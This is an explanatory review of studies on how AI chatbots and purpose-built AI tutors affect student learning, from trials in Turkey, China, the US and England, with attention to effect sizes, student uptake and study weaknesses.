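Both versions ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and differed only in instructions that students couldn't see. The instructions for GPT Base told the model to tutor the student but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer got one.

The instructions for GPT Tutor were much longer. The model had to ask for the student's work before helping, begin with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct solution to every problem and notes on likely mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and noted that a student might read the slope as 2 instead of 2/3. If so, the model had to point out that the equation wasn't yet in the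 form that shows the slope.

In the chat logs, students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and they did so at least once in all but a small fraction of their conversations. Students with GPT Tutor wrote more messages and spent 13% more time in the chat. Over the four sessions, they increasingly tried a solution themselves and asked for help with it.

GPT Base often gave wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a faulty method 42% of the time, and made an arithmetic slip 8% of the time. High school students who read a solution should catch an arithmetic slip more easily than a faulty method. Yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount, which suggests that students were copying without reading closely.

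### Thirty months in a Chinese county

In the Turkish trial, students used a tool the researchers had chosen, but at home students decide whether and how to use AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, about 90% of the county's secondary students. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of homework scores, homework times and monthly closed-book exam scores. In a June 2025 survey, students reported the month they had started using AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

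Nobody assigned AI at random here, so Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how much the users' scores changed with how much the non-users' scores changed over the same months:

effect = (change for users since the month before they started) − (change for students who never used AI)

Suppose students who started using AI in October averaged 100 in September and 84 in March, while students who never used it went from 100 to 104. The effect would be the difference between the two changes, −16 − 4 = −20. Comparing changes removes any constant difference in ability between users and non-users, as well as anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam in March.

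The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe what users would have done without AI, but they can check whether the groups moved together before the users started. They did move together, with average exam scores only about 0.2% apart over the ten months before adoption.

The results depend a great deal on how long a student had been using AI.

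| Outcome | Estimated effect | Students it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | Users, 6 to 10 months after starting |
| Time per homework assignment | −30%, from 64 to about 45 minutes | The same |
| Monthly exams | −20% | The same |
| Monthly exams | −13% | All users, averaged over every month since they started |
| High school and college entrance exams | −7% on each | All users who sat them in June 2025 |
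| High school entrance exam | −24% | Users who had started at least two years earlier |
| College entrance exam | −18% | Users who had started at least two years earlier |

The last two rows are easy to misread. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, an essay in the magazine *Education Next*, Riley (2026) reported that "overall student performance fell by 24 percent" on the high school entrance exam. That figure covers only the early adopters, and few students were using AI in 2023. The average fall for users was 7%, because most users in June 2025 had started fairly recently. On the monthly exams, Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the average for all students in the county, including non-users, by 9.9%.

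Losses were largest in social sciences (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). The strongest third of students lost 24% and the weakest third 16%. Students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost 5%, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%.

### Handing over the homework

Students who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment. Strömberg and colleagues therefore counted AI users who finished in under 50 minutes as outsourcing homework, and those who finished in under 45 as outsourcing all of it. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished in under 50 minutes and 50% in under 45. They got very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

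The other users spent 50 to 65 minutes on their homework, as long as many non-users, and did about as well in exams. Their homework scores were higher, so they were probably using AI for it. They had been average students before AI, so it is less likely that they did well simply because they were stronger students. Motivation or attentive parents could still explain part of the difference, since nobody assigned these students to spend longer on their homework.

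Among users with above-average homework scores, those who scored higher on homework tended to score lower on the exam. So a teacher who relies on homework marks to spot struggling students would miss many of them.

### How far to trust the Chinese figures

The most obvious weakness is that the study relies on students' own reports of when they started using AI, sometimes years later. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they did. In notes to a podcast episode about the study, *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, Henkel (2026) lists this as a limitation, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the lack of information about exam quality.

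The June paper's results partly address this. If students had named a month that was too late, their scores would have started to fall before that month, and they didn't. If they had named a month that was too early, the fall would look slower than it was but end up just as large.

A student whose marks had dropped might look back and date the AI use to just before the drop, which would produce a flat line followed by a fall even if AI had done nothing. Strömberg and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but the homework records are evidence against it, because homework time also began to fall only after the month each student named. The records also suggest that few students hid their AI use, since those who said they had never used it hardly ever finished in under 50 minutes. One might expect more of them to have finished that quickly, given that students copied from each other long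 before ChatGPT.

The county-wide exams gave every student in a grade the same questions, and the estimated loss on them was about 23%. Outside experts write and mark the entrance exams under strict security. Homework time runs from when a student opens an assignment until they submit it, so it includes breaks, but there is no obvious reason why AI users would take fewer breaks than other students.

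A student might also lose interest in school, start using AI, and fall behind for reasons that have little to do with AI. If so, similarly large drops in scores should appear among non-users, especially in 2022 and 2023, when almost no one used AI. Only five non-users in the whole sample had their scores fall by more than 20% in six months.

The size of the effect is a better reason for caution. Strömberg and colleagues describe it as similar to the 17% loss in Turkey, but percentages of an average score are a poor way to compare different tests. In mathematics the Chinese loss was 0.84 SD, over four times the Turkish one and enough to move an average student down to about the 20th percentile. A larger loss isn't surprising, since months of outsourcing should do more damage than one practice session. But users gave up only about 5% to 6% of their weekly study time. To explain so large a loss,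 either students must learn far more from an hour of homework than from an hour of lessons, or they must have been outsourcing other work too. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but a repeat of the study elsewhere could easily find a different size.

### Records that don't depend on students' memory

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), an American study, uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform for schools and colleges, rather than self-reports. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand over because the student must read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

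Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students. It fell by 9% in middle school and not detectably in grade 5, where children have less access to chatbots. On a college placement test, the gap appeared only when students worked unsupervised. If students had just become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

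The supervised test also included questions that checked whether students still knew material, which the platform chose without regard to the student's ability. On these questions, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. That would take students who had been getting 60% right down to about 53%, though with only 6,698 answers the data fit anything from about 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%.

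The platform can't detect which students used AI, so the study measures a change across all students and can't link a student's copying to that student's later mistakes. Still, its result is in the same direction as that of the Chinese study, which has quite different weaknesses.

### Two studies without a clear loss

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) asked 572 laboratory participants to study an unfamiliar topic by browsing the web, with AI assistance, or with guided AI, and then to take an exam without AI. Participants with AI attempted fewer practice questions, but their exam scores were no different on average.

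These results conflict less than they seem to. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could shift the difference between two of them by about 0.2 SD, roughly the size of the Turkish loss. The laboratory control group could also use the web, whereas the Turkish one had only books and notes. Effects also varied around the average. Women with high grades appeared to gain most from guided AI, while the effects for men and for students with low grades were weaker and in some cases negative.

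Copying seemed to matter here too. Participants who pasted practice questions into the chatbot got through more of them but did worse on the exam. Franco and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because participants chose whether to paste.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026), a small experiment at the University of Tehran, is weaker evidence. It divided 50 undergraduates on a summer statistics course into three groups. One practised without AI, one could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini freely, and one used the same model after training in how to ask for reasoning and hints. On the final exam, two weeks after the last quiz, the group without AI and the group with free use both averaged 56 out of 100. The trained group averaged 70, but only 37 students remained in the analysis, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

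The researchers also didn't assign students to groups at random. They balanced the groups by hand, using first-week scores, and later moved four students because of how they had used the chatbot. Two students with free access had used it as guided students were meant to, and two guided students had not. Amanlou and colleagues moved them before looking at the results, so they didn't pick the grouping that gave the best result. But a conscientious student may ask a chatbot for explanations and also study hard in other ways, and sorting by behaviour puts such students in the same group. The study found no sign that free use did harm, though with so few students it could have missed even a large loss in learning.

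### The effort explanation

Most of these researchers explain the losses similarly. Solving ten equations like 2(x + 3) = 14 is useful because the student has to recall the rule for brackets, apply it, notice when the result looks wrong, and fix it. Psychologists have found that recalling something in this way makes it easier to recall later, and does so better than rereading.

A chatbot lets a student hand in correct answers to ten equations without solving any of them. The homework mark goes up, so neither the student nor the teacher sees a problem. The student may even feel more confident, because a smooth solution is pleasant to read and struggling feels like failure. But the student then takes the exam with almost no practice at recalling the rules for solving them.

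The loss can grow over time. A student who hasn't learned to expand brackets will follow less of next month's lesson on quadratic equations and have more reason to ask the chatbot. This could explain why monthly exam scores in China kept falling for about six months and entrance-exam scores for about two years. It would also be one reason why short experiments understate the loss.

If this explanation is right, AI should harm learning only when students use it to skip the work, and the evidence mostly fits. The Turkish students who had to work for their hints lost almost nothing, and the same was true of the Chinese users who kept spending as long on their homework. Distraction does not explain the Turkish result well, because both AI groups had laptops and only one did worse.

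Participants in the Franco experiment who pasted questions into the AI completed more exercises, so the number completed is a bad measure of effort. The mismatch in the Chinese figures suggests that time spent is not a very good measure either. A better measure would be how much of the reasoning the student did, but that is difficult to record.

Even if students learn less when AI gives them the answers, a tutor that gives hints instead won't necessarily help them learn more. Students who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as students with textbooks, but learned no more. Perhaps the hints still spared them some of the thinking, or one short practice period was too little to show a gain. Tutors built for teaching have done better in some other trials.

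### Would a more accurate model remove the loss?

GPT Base got the problems in the Turkish study wrong about half the time, and a leading model today would rarely miss one. But the harm may not have come from wrong answers, so more accurate models may not have removed it.

To test whether GPT Base's mistakes had misled students, Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on exam problems when GPT Base had often been wrong about the matching practice problem. They found no significant effect from faulty methods and a small, uncertain one from arithmetic errors.

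The study's estimates also allow a rough prediction for a chatbot that makes no mistakes. On a practice problem that GPT Base always got right, students using it would have scored about 36 marks higher than the control group, compared with the 14 they actually gained. On the matching exam problem, they would still have scored about 3.5 marks lower than the control group, roughly two thirds of the original loss. The margin of error on that figure includes zero, so the evidence that the loss would remain is weak, but there is stronger evidence that a better model would make practice scores more misleading.

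The other evidence is indirect. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models correctly answered around 90% of questions from school homework and mock exams, yet students in the county they studied still lost ground. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined the results of many studies and found no significant difference between using ChatGPT-3.5 and using the stronger GPT-4. This comparison is rough because the studies also differed in subject, tests and length.

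Among Chinese students who had been using AI for five months, the loss in monthly exams shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, which is still a large loss. Models improved a great deal over that period. Strömberg and colleagues found the same decline when they followed a single group of early users, so the loss shrank not only because different students were starting to use AI. This gives the optimists some support, though the cause might be better models, students learning to use them more sensibly, or teachers changing the work they set.

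None of these studies varied only the chatbot's accuracy. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them, so the Turkish trial can't separate the effects of the two. A cleaner test would give two sets of classes the same answer-giving chatbot but include the correct solutions in the chatbot's instructions for only one set. If the effort explanation is right, the classes with the more accurate chatbot would hand in better practice work but do about as badly on the exam as the other classes.

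## Do AI tutors built for teaching improve learning?

The safeguards in GPT Tutor kept the Turkish students from falling behind, but those students learned no more than classmates with textbooks. Researchers have since run larger and longer trials of tutors built for teaching, with results ranging from a doubled learning gain to a fall in grades. The differences in results seem to depend more on what the comparison students were doing, and on whether anyone made sure students used the tutor, than on the quality of the AI.

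### Against a class, a textbook and ordinary revision

The largest gain came from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave 194 undergraduates two lessons, one in the classroom and one at home with PS2 Pal, a tutor they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They chose at random which lesson each student took at home. The median gain with the tutor was more than double that in class.

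The classroom lesson was a strong comparison because it used active learning, in which students spend much of the hour solving and discussing problems, and which usually beats lecturing. But the tutor had advantages that few chatbots have. As Potkalitsky notes in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, it had the correct solutions in advance, gave help one step at a time, and made students attempt the work before it explained anything. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the researchers also scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. The test came straight after the lesson and covered the same material, so the trial can't show whether students still knew the physics a month later. It is good evidence that a carefully scripted tutor can teach strong students who use it.

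Students revising from a textbook also did better with a tutor. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance could shift that figure by roughly 0.2 SD either way, so the gain may be much smaller or larger.

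Students with unrestricted access to the tutor did significantly better than those who had to read first. This counts against the idea that a tutor should always make students struggle before it helps. The result is still consistent with the effort explanation, because the tutor did not reduce the effort students put into reading.

*Interact More, Learn More?*, a paper presented in April 2026, reports a trial in an introductory university marketing course. Some students had an AI tutor that drew on the course materials, and others had conventional teaching. The two groups did not differ significantly in interest, confidence or academic performance, and students who used the tutor more often did no better than those who used it less.

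The best positive evidence from ordinary schools is for Medly, a tutoring platform for GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at about 16. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested it with students in Years 9 and 10 who had already studied the topics in class. Each week for four weeks, the Medly group did a half-hour activity in biology, chemistry or physics. The control group spent the same time revising the same topic with any resources except Medly, including other revision platforms in some classes.

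On a final test marked out of 35, the Medly students averaged 13.95 and the control students 11.39. The effect was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for sample size), with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.48.

Dropout may have skewed the comparison. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last one. The control group lost 33.2% of its students, and the Medly group lost 27.7%. Medly may have kept some students in the trial who would otherwise have left and who happened to be good at science.

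A technique that economists call Lee bounds gives a worst case. Medly kept 72.3% of its students and the control group 66.8%, so about 7.6% of the Medly students who finished have no counterpart in the control group. If these were the highest scorers and scores follow a bell curve, removing them lowers the Medly average by about 0.15 SD, which leaves an effect of a little under 0.2 SD. If they were the lowest scorers, the effect would be nearer 0.5 SD. So the uneven dropout alone probably didn't produce the result. The calculation assumes that Medly never caused anyone to drop out, and nobody knows how the 285 missing students would have scored.

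The test is another reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere. It consisted of five GCSE-style questions, and Medly gives students practice in writing exam answers, which it marks against the exam boards' criteria. An AI marked the test answers, and the class teacher then approved or changed the marks. Teachers probably knew which students had used Medly, which could have raised some marks.

### How much of the gain comes from the AI

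Medly chooses questions, adjusts their difficulty, marks the answers and talks to the student, so its trial can't show which of these helped. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving both groups the same software and changing one part of it for one group.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the order of the practice problems between groups. The students came from ten high schools in Taipei and took a five-month Python programming course from January to June 2025. They all had the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or problems picked by an algorithm.

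To pick well, the algorithm has to estimate what the student knows. The established method is *knowledge tracing*, which uses a student's right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that the student has mastered a skill. This works badly for programming because nearly every first attempt fails on a typo, so students would appear never to learn anything. Chung and colleagues therefore had a language model read the student's work, count the serious attempts, and rate how productively the student had talked to the chatbot.

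The algorithm keeps many guesses about the student's starting level, speed of learning and ceiling. After each problem, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the new evidence. It then simulates many possible sequences of further problems, finds the one with the best predicted outcome, and sets the first problem in that sequence.

At the end of the course, the students took a written exam without devices. Those with the algorithm scored 0.15 SD higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. They had completed no more problems than the others, but had spent longer on them and made more attempts. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

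The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers left out students who dropped out, students flagged for cheating, and some whose course was not comparable. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. The result may not carry over to less committed students, since the course led to a government certificate that counted towards college applications. Jill Barshay of the *Hechinger Report* also points out that many of the students had highly educated parents.

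Both groups in this trial had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot helped anyone, though people often cite it as proof that AI tutors work. It does show that choosing the next problem well helps. But it doesn't separate the effect of adaptive problem choice, which older software also offered, from the effect of the language model's reading of the student's work. The evidence that the model's reading matters comes from simulations.

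Khanmigo has had a much harder test in ordinary remedial classes. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily small-group session of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the study randomly chose one or two grades to switch to Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included some practice software without a chatbot.

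The switch raised scores on a standardised mathematics test by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year alone. These figures average over everyone in the chosen grades who had started in the programme, including students who had since done well enough to leave it. In the second year only about 61% were still taking part. The effect on those students is roughly the average effect divided by their share:

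effect on participants = effect of the offer / share who took part = 0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

The formula assumes that the programme did nothing for the students who had left. If they kept some of what they had learned, 0.14 is too high.

Khan Academy prefers the 0.14 figure and describes it as the benefit of its platform and Khanmigo over rival software. That is fair for the package as a whole, but it credits Khanmigo with gains that the exercises might have produced alone. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour in the average classroom and 0.0086 in classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills efficiently. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole effect, though the trial doesn't rule out a contribution from the tutor for students who used it seriously.

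Settling this requires comparing the same software with and without AI, which a companion experiment in the same district did. The experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, is the only study in Adak and colleagues' audit that reached the top level of evidence. More than 6,000 middle-school students practised on a mathematics program called NUMI and were randomly assigned to get either AI help or only the program's own help. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more of the attempted ones correctly. Much less of this benefit was visible on a test a week later, where Oreopoulos and Low report that the AI's effect was positive but small and imprecise.

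### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The most discussed negative result comes from a tool that the University of Maryland built for its own courses. Before offering the Virtual Study Assistant to all 40,000 students, the university asked its education researchers to test it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues published the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, searched materials that each instructor had chosen, and sat inside the course website. In autumn 2025, the researchers put instructors who taught the same or similar courses into groups, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 instructors to have the assistant in their courses. The study included 2,379 undergraduates.

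Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that would arise by chance 5 to 10 times in 100 if the assistant had no effect. Participation in online quizzes, discussions and assignments was also 0.90 SD lower among students with access. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college as for other students.

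Bartanen (2026), an education professor, objected in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that so few students used the tool that it should have had no measurable effect. About 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and engineering courses. The assistant answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term.

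This objection is strong. By the formula from the Khanmigo trial, if the assistant harmed only the students who used it, each user would have lost 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, often after one conversation with a chatbot. In the Turkish trial, where students copied answers throughout their practice, the loss was only about 0.2 SD.

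Liu and colleagues therefore needed an explanation that doesn't depend on use. They write that readers must take "the broader AI environment in the university and society into account". In a critical account, *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the blogger L O L G O P (2026) suggests more concretely that an assistant inside the course website may have made AI use look expected or permitted, and so changed how students worked even if they never opened it. On its page about the trial, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the university tells instructors that the findings held even for students who had access but didn't use the tool.

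This could be true, since students had other AI tools and a signal from the instructor might well have led some to use them more. But students in the comparison courses had the same tools. For the signal to lower the average grade by 0.37 SD, an assistant that most students didn't use would have had to make a large part of the class depend on AI, and nobody recorded what students did with their private chatbots. In the survey, users of the assistant were more likely to say they asked their instructors fewer questions, but they were a small minority and had chosen to use it.

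Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. Liu and colleagues assigned instructors at random, so the trial has only 30 independent units despite its 2,379 students. Some instructors grade harder than others or set less online work. If the average grade for the same course typically varies by 0.4 SD between instructors, two groups of 15 could easily differ by as much as 0.29 SD, the size of the overall result, even if the assistant had no effect. If instructors vary by only 0.2 SD, chance could explain about half of the result. The estimate for sections of the same course is a fairer comparison, but it rests on even fewer instructors.

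The outcome measures add to the doubt. Instructors knew whether their course had the assistant when they gave final grades, and the courses had no common test taken without AI. Online participation depends on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets. Most of the students never opened the assistant, so the drop of 0.90 SD looks more like a difference between courses, or a change in how the instructors ran them, than an effect of using the assistant.

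So the trial is poor evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and it hardly tested tutoring. It is much better evidence that putting an optional assistant in a course website does little good, because few students will use it. The university seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study," and the university was still holding back the wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

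### Getting students to use a tutor

Low take-up is common, even when schools set aside time for the tool. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI reading platform with elementary school children. Among children left to use it on their own, nearly half never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reported that the children who logged on were more likely to be strong students already. Some children may have found the platform dull, and some teachers may have preferred, perhaps rightly, to use the time for something else.

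Opening a tutor is also different from learning with it. Almost every student in the Tennessee trial (96%) sent Khanmigo a message at some point, but few made a habit of it. On two practice days out of three, the typical student didn't write to it at all. Even in exercises where something went wrong, which is when a tutor should be most useful, the typical student messaged it only 17% of the time. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type:

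| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Anything off the subject, such as asking for an essay on the history of pizza | 9.3% |

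The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" may be putting in as little effort as possible or doing exactly what the tutor asked. But students rarely began a mathematical conversation themselves. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student can use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

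Among the Maryland students who did use their assistant, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. A tutor can only respond to a student's reasoning if the student shares it, and struggling students often don't know what to ask. Oreopoulos and Low add that people tend to avoid asking for help and to put off effort whose benefits come later.

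Making a tutor easier to reach may not be enough to get students to use it more. At the end of January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened automatically soon after the exercise page loaded, whereas students previously had to click an icon. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it.

Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, did better. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes its use by 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, during the 2025–26 school year. Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, studied this one too. Teachers chose the problems, and students could speak to a cartoon version of their teacher, which answered aloud and could speak Spanish and six other languages. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week. That is a higher share than the "five-percent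 problem" predicts, a rule of thumb that only about one student in twenty uses educational software as its makers intend. But only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, which is close to that rule of thumb.

Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end mathematics test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Use was not randomly assigned, so the gap may come from motivation rather than from the site. Because teachers set the problems, some of the difference may also come from teachers who set practice regularly and are good at other parts of the job. Similarly, in the Medly trial, each extra question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks, and Harrison and colleagues do not treat this as cause and effect.

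Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the Goblins study, equates 0.11 SD with three months of learning. Chung and colleagues equate their 0.15 SD with six to nine months. At Accelerate's rate, 0.15 SD would be about four months.

Most of the trials with clear gains gave students a set time, a set task or an incentive to use the tutor. The Harvard students had appointments and supervision, the Taipei students had to finish their problems to get a certificate, and the Medly students had a set task each week. The Tennessee schools required the practice but left the conversation optional, and the Maryland students did not have to use any of it. Nobody has compared these arrangements directly, but the pattern across this handful of trials suggests that a school should decide when and for what students will use a tutor before worrying much about which one to buy.

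### The results side by side

| Study | AI tutor | Students | Comparison | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | PS2 Pal, on GPT-4 | 194 Harvard undergraduates | Active-learning class | Straight after the lesson | Median gain more than doubled |
| Harrison and colleagues | Medly | 929 English school students, 644 at the end | Self-directed revision | GCSE-style test after four weeks | +0.33 SD |
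| Fischer and colleagues | Tutor alongside a textbook | 334 university students | Textbook alone | Exam after studying | +0.23 SD |
| Chung and colleagues | Chatbot with problems chosen by an algorithm | 770 Taipei high-school students | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | Written exam after five months | +0.15 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Middle-school students behind in mathematics, 18 schools | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | Standardised test | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
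| *Making AI Tutoring Productive* | NUMI with AI help | Over 6,000 middle-school students | NUMI without AI help | One week later | Positive, small and imprecise |
| *Interact More, Learn More?* | Tutor using course materials | University marketing students | Conventional teaching | Academic performance | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Virtual Study Assistant, on GPT-4o | 2,379 undergraduates | Same or similar courses without it | Final course grades | −0.37 SD within the same course, −0.29 SD overall |
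| Barshay, on Goblins (not randomised) | Goblins | 6,000 middle-school students | Similar students who used it less | Year-end standardised test | +0.11 SD among regular users |

The positive effects are smaller on broader tests. A test on one physics lesson, taken straight after it, measures what the tutor has just covered. A standardised mathematics test covers far more than a student practises in half an hour a week, so the same tutor would have a much smaller effect on it. Medly's 0.33 SD on a single science topic therefore doesn't mean it is four times as good as Khanmigo.

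The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in eleven schools in Ghana, where two sessions a week at school raised scores by about 0.36 SD. They note that older practice software has had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. In the Tennessee schools, most of the other students were already using some software.

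Trials of older mathematics software typically find gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, and Khanmigo's effect falls within that range. Human tutoring averages about 0.3 SD, but the intensive kind often costs several thousand dollars per student per year, while the Tennessee programme cost about $15. A gain of 0.06 SD may be well worth that price, as long as the school doesn't expect the programme to replace a human tutor.

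### What the reviews add

The number of studies that can establish cause and effect is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's March 2026 review of AI in schools found 20 among about 800 studies, and its November update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, counted 52. The added studies were published between October 2025 and June 2026. Five of them tested tools for students in American schools, which none of the 20 in the March review had done. Stanford's reviewers warn against generalising from this set to American schools as a whole. The group's earlier brief, *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors.

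Averages across many studies look much more favourable than the results of large trials. A 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan of 51 experiments with ChatGPT found a positive effect on learning overall. But Chung and colleagues found that 31 of the 44 studies in it that measured learning performance lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had about 36 students, and 89% of the comparisons had fewer than 100 students in each group.

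Small studies can push an average up even if every one of them is honest. With 36 students in each group, an effect has to be about 0.46 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD and researchers mostly publish significant results, the published small studies will be the ones where chance greatly inflated the effect, and their average will be several times too high. A trial with thousands of students can detect a much smaller effect, which is one reason to trust the 0.06 SD from Tennessee more than a large pooled average. Chung and colleagues also found that most earlier experiments had changed several things at once or compared the AI with weak alternatives.

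Trials take so long that the product often changes before the results appear. Harrison and colleagues call this a "moving intervention" and propose short trials that schools repeat with each new version, accumulating estimates over time. Maryland tested a 2024 model in late 2025, and schools can now buy far more capable ones. A stronger model will make fewer mistakes and should be better at noticing a student's confusion, but neither helps a student who never types anything. In response, Khan Academy has made Khanmigo start conversations throughout a practice session, but this version reached its partner districts only after the Tennessee trial had ended. It may draw more students in, though the January change that made the window open by itself is not an encouraging precedent.

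## What does a human supervisor add?

In most of the trials with clear gains, adults decided when students would use the AI tutor. Companies and researchers have also tried four ways for adults to share in the teaching itself. A person can approve every message before the student sees it. The AI can advise a human tutor, who writes to the student. A person can keep students working while the AI teaches them. Or the AI can work alone and bring in a person when a student needs one.

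The direct way to measure what a human supervisor adds is to test the same AI tutor with and without one. Among trials of supervised AI tutors, only the two by Robinson and colleagues did that. The others compare a supervised AI tutor with a human tutor alone or with no tutor, so most of the evidence is indirect and consists of what supervisors changed, how long they took, and how their students did.

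### Approving every message

Eedi, a British company, runs a mathematics platform that schools use in lessons. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's wrong answer suggests what they have misunderstood. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes a trial on this platform in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. After a wrong answer, 91 of the students always saw a pre-written hint, and the other 74 entered a text chat. Each chat was randomly assigned either to a human tutor, who wrote the messages, or to LearnLM, which drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace.

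The 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they switched between the two roles on the same day. Students saw the same screen either way. This version of LearnLM came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model. Its instructions included the correct answer and the likely misconception, so it didn't have to diagnose the misconception itself, which models often get wrong.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. They changed the other messages for three main reasons:

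| Reason for the change | Share of the 926 changed messages | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, usually to let a student who had the answer move on | 44.3% | 11% |
| Clarity or accuracy | 33.6% | 9% |
| Tone | 19.5% | 5% |

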